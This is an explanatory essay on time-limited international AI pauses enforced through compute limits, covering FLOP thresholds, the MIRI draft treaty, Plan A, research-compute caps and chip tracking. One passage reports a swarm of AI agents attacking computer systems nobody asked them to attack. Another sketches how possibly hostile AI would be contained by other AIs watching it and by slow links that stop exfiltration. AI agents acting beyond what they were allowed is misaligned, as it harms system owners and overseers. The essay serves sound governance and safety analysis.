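# Time-limited international pauses on AI development: verifying, enforcing and tightening limits on computing power

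## Compute limits and the case for a pause of a few years

An international pause on AI development is an agreement among states to stop training more capable AI systems for a set period or until certain conditions hold. Several proposals would enforce a pause by limiting computing power, or compute, which AI developers need in enormous quantities and find hard to hide. States would agree on a compute limit and forbid or monitor any training run or chip cluster above it. Inspectors would count the world's AI chips and check what their owners do with them. The agreement would have to include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. No such agreement exists as of December 2026.

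Supporters of a slowdown want more time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

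Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a year or two is too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland writes that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably cannot get those years without a deal. In the project's own model, milder measures cause little delay. Requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model to help build the next one would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians from an illustrative model with very wide uncertainty. Much of the dispute over whether a treaty is necessary seems to depend on how long alignment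 will take, which nobody knows.

### Training, post-training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the model predicts each next fragment of text across trillions of words, and a training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. This is the stage that has traditionally used thousands of chips for months. Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, whether to answer a question or to work on a software project for a day.

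An agreement's effect depends a good deal on which of these stages count toward its compute limit. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Yet post-training improvements could raise a model's abilities by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because so many people fine-tune the same model so many times that nobody could keep re-measuring it. The explanatory text of the European Union's AI Act instead counts the compute for everything a developer does to strengthen a model before release, including generating synthetic training data. The EU's method looks safer for a pause, because developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning since the 1% figure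 was reported in 2024.

Inference poses a different difficulty. A pause on training need not switch off the models that people already use, so most chips would keep running, and the chips that serve customers can also train models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one way to enforce the simplest pause it describes, a domestic one, is to make companies use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which leaves none for training. Somebody would still have to check that companies comply. The rule has to specify outside customers because a company's own AI agents also use inference when they do research on the next model.

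### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. People often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as distance and speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

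A developer can estimate the total from the model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who cannot see the model can estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time, and the utilization, which is the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilization matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An inspector who finds a large gap between the two totals has reason to ask the developer about it.

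The usual yardstick is the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, one H100 performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

That amount is one H100-year. Other chips count as H100-equivalents in proportion to their speed, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and newer chips count as several.

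| Training run | H100-years | H100s needed to finish in three months | Legal threshold at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 77 | 310 | |
| 10^25 FLOP | 770 | 3,100 | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,700 | 31,000 | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 77,000 | 310,000 | |

The two laws in the table require developers who train above their thresholds to notify the authorities and report on tests and security, but neither forbids the training. Heim and Koessler think this is about as much as a compute threshold can justify. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it as a first filter, with tests of what a model can do deciding what happens next. A pause depends much more on the threshold, because crossing it is itself the violation. Such a rule will stop some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones. The argument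 for accepting these errors is that rival governments can check a quantity of compute, whereas a capability test requires access to the other side's model and agreement about what the result means.

### Why chips and not algorithms

AI developers need chips, data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns). Chips are the easiest of these for a state to control because they are physical objects that can be counted. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits, although China has its own smaller supply chain. Chips also need power, and a thousand Nvidia H100s with their cooling draw more than a megawatt. Algorithms are harder to control because they are information. A researcher can memorize a new training method and take it across a border, and no inspector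 can establish how many copies of it exist.

Heim and Koessler add three practical advantages. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for the finished model. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. And a developer who evades a limit by using less compute will generally get a weaker model, as long as methods stay the same.

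### Algorithmic progress

They don't stay the same. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third every year (an invented rate, to keep the arithmetic easy). States agree on a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which leaves a tenfold margin. The capability needs 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and a few weeks later the requirement falls below the limit. From then on, a developer can build the dangerous system without breaking the agreement.

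In general, if the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year and the limit starts a factor *m* below it, the limit lasts log *m* / log *g* years. Each further tenfold cut in the limit therefore adds the same amount of time, about 2.1 years in this example. Ten years at the invented rate would reduce the requirement from 7,700 H100-years to about seven weeks on a single H100. This shows why the length of a pause matters so much, but it isn't a forecast. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a pause would probably slow algorithmic progress too, and the rate could change for other reasons.

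### Three claims

The argument for a time-limited pause comes to this:

1. A coalition that includes the United States and China could verify and enforce compute limits for a few years, possibly longer.
2. Keeping this up for decades is much harder, because the compute needed to build dangerous AI keeps falling.
3. The coalition can compensate by lowering the limit, up to a point.

The AI Futures Project is the clearest supporter of trying for an enforceable deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown, for which the project has published a detailed scenario. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei is among the doubters. In his September essay, he supports coordination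 with authoritarian governments only to the extent that it is possible, and singles out the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The worry about decades comes from an older debate about domestic regulation. Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, argued in 2024 that they may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that better algorithms do weaken the link between a threshold and a level of risk, but that this would probably happen gradually. A regulator who can revise the threshold every year can manage gradual change. The same change is more serious for a treaty, because rival powers must agree to every revision.

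Heim and Koessler also count better algorithms as a reason to lower a compute threshold. But they warn that as compute gets cheaper and methods improve, more developers with modest resources will reach any given threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive. Lowering the threshold would bring in even more of these developers. Heim and Koessler were discussing notification rules. A ban would presumably be more burdensome and expensive, because the coalition would have to watch small clusters belonging to universities and ordinary businesses.

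### The politics in December 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They left open whether and when to use those tools. Lifland and colleagues responded with proposals for the United States to start slowing down on its own. They argue that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

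Amodei's September essay took up the letter's phrase. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf himself doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public.

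In a second essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not get there first, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. A week later he sounded a little more open. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. EconoTimes reports in *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) that he thought a joint temporary halt could be worth considering but questioned whether it would last, and preferred broader measures such as national regulation and controls on chip exports. So he firmly opposes a unilateral pause, but objects to a joint one mainly because he doubts it would last.

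The Trump administration has shown little interest in binding limits. On September 29 the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The president also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

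During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 23–25, Trump nonetheless agreed to a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further round due in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the American text says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mills (2026) notes in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the visit produced no binding agreement on AI, though Xi called publicly for AI to remain "under human control". Beijing afterwards called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

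The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). None of these reports mentions a limit on compute or training. Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

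## What a pause would forbid

If Washington and Beijing negotiated a limit on compute, they would have to decide what it forbids, and existing proposals differ widely. Some would cap the size of a training run, at limits ranging from 10^24 FLOP to a thousand times that. Others would restrict how capable a model may become, or how much of its compute a company may spend on research, instead of capping the size of runs.

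### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written by MIRI staff. It proposes a halt that could last for decades, during which people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. The treaty would also ban some AI research and let members act against a state that tries to build superintelligence anyway.

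Four numbers define the limits on compute:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and inspectors monitor them.
- Post-training of a model that predates the agreement may use at most 10^23 FLOP.
- Anyone who owns a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must keep it in a registered facility that inspectors can enter.

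The ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a guess with a safety margin, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. In August 2025 it was a little below the compute used to train some good but not leading models, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the institute didn't consider even the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. The institute chose a lower limit because it expected a year or two to pass before any agreement took effect, during which better algorithms would make it possible to train a more capable model with 10^24 FLOP.

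Sixteen months of that time have passed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves about what 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in August 2025, so the proposed limit already permits models roughly as capable as those it was supposed to stay below. The institute suspected that the true rate was much faster.

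States have agreed before to limits below what they already had. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scrapping AI models is harder because many can be downloaded by anyone. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many of them had published the parameters. A treaty can't stop people from running those copies, but it can stop them from making large modifications, so the draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. It also counts any further training of an old model as post-training, so a developer can't get the higher limit by calling the work something else.

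The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed innocuous. Above it, a developer would have to submit all of its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the training run in writing. The monitoring is also meant to show the coalition how much algorithms are improving despite the ban on research.

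The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would catch more cheats but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a data center of 100,000 chips is easy to find and one of 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but accepted this because it cared more about keeping the training limits low.

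The treaty's technical body could make exceptions and authorize larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests, unless the United States or China objected.

### How long 16 chips take

The last two numbers belong together. A limit on FLOP is easy to break in secret if unregistered chips can reach it quickly, so the right size for an unregistered cluster depends on how long it would take to do something forbidden. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. With the 40% utilization that the conversion from H100s to FLOP assumed earlier, the answer is quite different:

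16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days.

Most of the difference comes from precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. The usual figure for an H100's top speed, 10^15 FLOP per second, is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the chip performs about twice as many operations per second, with some loss of accuracy, and Scher and colleagues assume a developer makes this work. They also assume 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Together, these assumptions make the cluster 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as fast, which reduces the time from 18 days to about 7.

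Each answer is correct for the developer it describes, but a treaty should probably plan for the faster developer. The draft rates a cluster by its 16-bit speed but counts every 8-bit operation in full toward the FLOP limits. A cluster just small enough to stay unregistered can therefore use up its FLOP allowance at twice its rated speed by running 8-bit operations.

The owner of 16 unregistered chips could enter the monitored range within weeks. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, where training is banned outright, would take a hundred times as long, which is two years on the optimistic assumptions and about five on the others. Someone serious about training a prohibited model would therefore hide more chips.

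### Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario for an international slowdown, contains no FLOP limit like MIRI's. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the project's authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3 and 15%.

In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and halt all new training runs. Existing models keep running, and each side installs devices in the other's data centers to confirm that nobody is training models. A total ban is crude, but because any training breaks the deal, inspectors don't have to measure how large a run is.

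Development resumes in 2030 under different rules. Companies must publish almost all their AI research, so that rivals and outside experts can see how they train each model. Governments steer them toward using more compute rather than finding better algorithms, which nobody can take back once they leak. The world's stock of compute grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, according to Hamamoto. This is nearly the opposite of the MIRI agreement, which keeps training runs small for as long as it lasts.

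After 2030, Plan A limits how capable AI models may be, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario. Both countries raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. The reasoning for stopping there is that people could still contain AI of about that level even if it were hostile. It would run in guarded data centers, with AIs from other companies watching everything it did and connections so slow that smuggling out a copy of the model would take decades. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence. During the pause, the expert-level AIs work on alignment, and in 2040 regulators cautiously let development continue.

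Astral Codex Ten adds that the last date is partly for the sake of the story. If the AIs reported needing until 2100 to be sure, Alexander would give them that long. The project nonetheless prefers this plan to an indefinite halt, mainly because it expects any treaty to collapse eventually.

A ceiling on capability is closer to what people worry about than a ceiling on FLOP, but a developer can only test a model after training at least part of it. If a run overshoots the ceiling, the forbidden model already exists. Public research would help, since other countries' experts could see a run coming and object, but they would still have to predict what it will produce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that nobody can make such predictions reliably, and gives this as the main reason for using FLOP.

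### A cap on research compute

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean, who also co-wrote Plan A, published a milder measure that companies could adopt almost at once. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027. The rest would go to serving customers, safety research and other uses, and outside auditors would check the figures. In the paper's illustration of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%.

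Capabilities research includes training stronger models, experiments to improve algorithms, producing training data, and running the company's own AI agents on any of these. Work that helps with both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the category precisely. In an August proposal, Lifland and colleagues tried to get around this problem by requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. A company that used the 25% for capabilities research would have to publish the results, which would help its competitors.

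Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to work on something more durable. The cap still compares well with Amodei's suggested 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran that wait through the AI Futures Project's model and found it would delay superintelligence by about four months.

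A simple formula gives a sense of where a year might come from. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Cutting research compute from 64% of the total to 15% leaves about 23% of it. With an exponent of 0.45 on compute, progress would run at roughly half speed (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52) if labor stayed the same. Labor would fall too, because a growing part of it consists of AI agents that run on the same capped compute. These figures are illustrative, and the exponents are uncertain.

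The cap has an obvious gap. It limits a share, not an amount, so a company that doubles its chips may double its research. It also allows large training runs. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use its 15% to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks. Lifland and colleagues add that a constant share gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak. They would prefer the extra time later, when the risk is greater and AI can help more with alignment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, with a second cap on individual training runs in case companies evade the first. That seems better suited to a treaty, since a rival government cares how much research the other side does, not what fraction of its chips it uses.

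### The limits side by side

Other proposals set international limits up to a thousand times higher than MIRI's. *Toward a global regime for compute governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) set it at 10^27 FLOP.

The practical effect of these numbers depends on how much compute companies now use, which they rarely disclose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, indicated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

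| Proposal | What it would forbid | A training run of 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training of older models above 10^23 | 100 times over the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above 10^25 FLOP | 10 times over the limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | Training above 10^27 FLOP | A tenth of the limit |
| Aguirre | Training above 10^27 FLOP | A tenth of the limit |
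| Plan A | All new training in 2029; later, models above an agreed capability | Forbidden in 2029; later depends on the model |
| Larsen and Dean | Spending over 15% of a company's compute on capabilities research | Allowed if it fits within the 15% |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped Anthropic from training most of its 2026 models. It might prevent much larger runs in future, but on its own it could hardly count as a pause today. Kaplan's figure is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show how many of the models would have exceeded a limit of 10^25. MIRI's limit is the only one in the table far below Kaplan's figure, and it would also require the most intrusive inspections.

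### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP also advanced the frontier, which complicates proposals to limit AI by limiting FLOP. If companies can build more capable models without larger training runs, the size of a run is a weaker indicator of danger. Critics of FLOP limits suggest several ways companies could do this.

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers reinforcement learning because it defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters. Its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is also tighter than it looks. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to pre-train, the limit is a thousandth of the original compute, or a tenth of the usual share that Heim and Koessler reported for fine-tuning. But MIRI acknowledges that nobody understands the returns to post-training very well, and a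 clever method might achieve a good deal within the limit.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer can give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's outputs. The compute used to train the large model isn't counted in the small model's total. A pause limits the damage, since there are no new large models to distill, and a distilled model is generally weaker than the original. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI inspectors would see the training data and could refuse a run that relied on distillation, but nobody would check smaller runs. Lifland and colleagues' proposal has a similar problem, because a company could train on its customers' conversations with a model. They want companies to promise not to do this and not to buy data generated by other companies' AI.

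The MIRI draft deliberately leaves inference, the running of finished models, unrestricted so that people can keep using existing AI. But a developer can get better results from a finished model without changing its parameters, by letting it work for longer or by running thousands of copies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, or much of the work of AI research, the treaty would have to control inference as well, which would take more invasive measures. They gave this in 2025 as a reason to act early. Amodei now gives AI's contribution to AI research as a reason to slow down, so the draft may already need the controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid. The compute-share cap handles this better because it counts the AI agents that a company runs for its own research.

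The main defense of FLOP limits is that no other measure is as easy to estimate in advance and check from outside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also argues that FLOP would be a better proxy for capability during a pause than it is now. Much of the mismatch between FLOP and capability comes from new methods and better data, and the institute's proposed treaty would restrict research on both. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the compute limit depend on these research restrictions, which are much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

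## Accounting for the world's AI chips

Inspectors can count the chips in a building only if they know about the building. An agreement on compute therefore has to begin with something like a census of existing AI chips and the ones that factories will make next. Declared compute is the chips that owners have reported and inspectors can monitor, and hidden compute is all the rest. A state would need hidden compute to run a covert project, which is a secret effort to develop AI in violation of the agreement.

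Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a forbidden cluster could get before such a census stopped working. (A GPU is the kind of processor that runs most AI.) Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. Their principle is that wherever someone has enough chips to break the agreement, those chips must be under control. That leaves states with three problems:

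- sending all new chips to monitored sites;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared;
- stopping the owners of monitored chips from using them for something forbidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings, and the largest group concerns chips that inspectors are already watching. Two of the proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, contain no measures for finding hidden chips. This seems like a serious omission, because Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, hidden chips will be the first place where enforcement fails.

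### New chips

Most steps in making an AI chip have very few suppliers. TSMC prints the circuits of almost all the world's advanced processors, using ASML's lithography machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce this memory. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into a single unit, and no other company does this on a scale comparable to TSMC's.

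Koopmanschap and Barten would record every new AI chip at the factory and track it through testing, packaging and delivery until it is installed in a monitored site. By default, states would block transfers of chips and chipmaking machines to anyone outside the system. They would also halt production at any factory whose output they couldn't track. Inspectors could check records from different manufacturing steps against each other. An H100 carries five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if a manufacturer receives five million stacks but reports only 900,000 chips, inspectors would ask about the other half a million.

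If tracking broke down, the coalition could stop chip production altogether. This would be feasible because there are few factories, packaging plants and memory makers, and it would quickly affect AI companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says chip manufacturing increasingly limits how fast AI companies can add compute, even though five American companies plan to spend almost $700 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure.

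Small thefts matter more as the limit falls. A standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s, so under MIRI's limit of 16, three stolen servers would be enough for an illegal cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this, but they don't see a particular cluster size at which tracking stops working. They are also not very worried about secret factories, because plants that make leading AI chips are too large and complicated to build in secret today. If smaller plants ever became good enough, they would still be easier to find than the data centers inspectors would be searching for by then.

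An agreement that tracked only new chips would cover most of the world's compute after about a year, provided that production kept growing. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With steady growth at that rate, 60% of all the AI compute ever sold is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). Tracking only new chips therefore suits Plan A, under which production grows enormously. MIRI's draft would cap production, so the chips that existed at the start would remain a large share of the total, and finding them would matter much more.

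### China's own chips

The list of Western, Taiwanese and Korean suppliers leaves out China's domestic industry, which is small but important for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any of the largest American owners, and that their share had been falling. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, partly because official Nvidia exports to China paused after Washington tightened its controls. The comparison with Nvidia uses the chips' rated speed, and Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice.

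Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is the obvious place for inspectors to count them. Nvidia's and TSMC's records are of little use here. The United States can start with Nvidia's accounts to find out how many of its chips went to China legally, but for Ascend chips it would depend on Chinese records and on its own inspectors in Chinese factories. Those inspectors would also learn how many usable chips SMIC gets from each batch of silicon. Washington could use that figure to judge how well its export controls are working, so Beijing might reasonably hesitate to reveal it.

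Astral Codex Ten says the chip supply would be easy to control, because every relevant factory is in the United States, China or a state that depends on one of them. The two governments would tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both would check that they did. Each government probably can control its own factories, but it is less clear how each would verify that the other was doing so. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not model this.

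### Chips that already exist

Sales records are the natural starting point for counting chips that have already left the factory. Most of these chips went to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. If these five companies handed over accurate inventories, inspectors could account for most of the world's AI compute from the start.

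Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to work out how much of the total anyone can trace from public information:

| Owner | AI chips, in millions |
| --- | --- |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Chinese companies, counted as one group | 1.1 |
| Others, some known and some not | 3.4 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million chips, but they almost certainly mean H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million of those had been sold by the end of 2025. About 78% of the total has a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

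Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns the chips but not where they are, and American companies often build data centers abroad. A separate Epoch AI catalog of large data centers gives locations for about 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI also estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. When an agreement took effect, millions of chips would be in warehouses, on ships or at server factories, and someone would have to count those too.

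The figures are also nearly a year old. If the total has kept growing at 2.5-fold a year, it should now be very roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, with more than half of the world's AI compute added since the count.

Governments could account for chips much better than Epoch AI, which relies on company disclosures and industry analysts' estimates. A state can demand invoices and require every owner to declare its chips. It can then record each chip's serial number and location in a registry and compare the registry with manufacturers' sales. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include a registry of chip locations. MIRI's draft would go further by moving every cluster above its limit into a monitored facility. No other proposal among the eight requires this, though Plan A does something similar with licensed data centers that both countries can inspect.

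Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a verification system should track chips rather than search for data centers, because inspectors might not detect data centers reliably enough, especially if someone spreads a project over several low-power sites. About 500 data centers worldwide can already supply more than 10 megawatts, so a covert project could hide among ordinary ones. The argument seems persuasive for chips with good records, but the coalition would still need to search for buildings to find the others.

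### How burdensome is a registry?

Some critics of Plan A called its chip rules a global panopticon. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Alexander guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few percent. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly adopted several intrusive rules as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. For example, manufacturers must check who their customers are and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

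The registry would exclude phones and laptops. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary consumers rarely own one. Plan A estimates that training a single frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could use that many in secret, although this could change if production of consumer devices grew substantially.

The comparison with medicines works well for chip factories and Google, but less well for MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, which would apply to university departments and medium-sized businesses with no experience of arms inspections.

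### Smuggled chips

Sales records are least useful for chips that someone has already diverted. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain. Epoch AI quotes an older estimate that over 100,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024. Its own total for China, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the table, excludes smuggled chips.

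If each smuggled chip counts as one H100, the larger estimate would bring China's total to the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, nearly 30% of it smuggled. Washington wouldn't know how many smuggled chips to expect, so if Beijing declared them when it joined an agreement, Washington couldn't tell whether the declaration was complete.

Location verification might prevent some of this in future. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a signal gets to the chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, assesses whether such methods are practical and worth their cost for enforcing export controls. They would also help a registry, because inspectors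 could check a chip's declared location without going there. This method can't locate a chip that never responds, but inspectors would then have a reason to visit its declared address.

### Can states find 98.5% of the chips?

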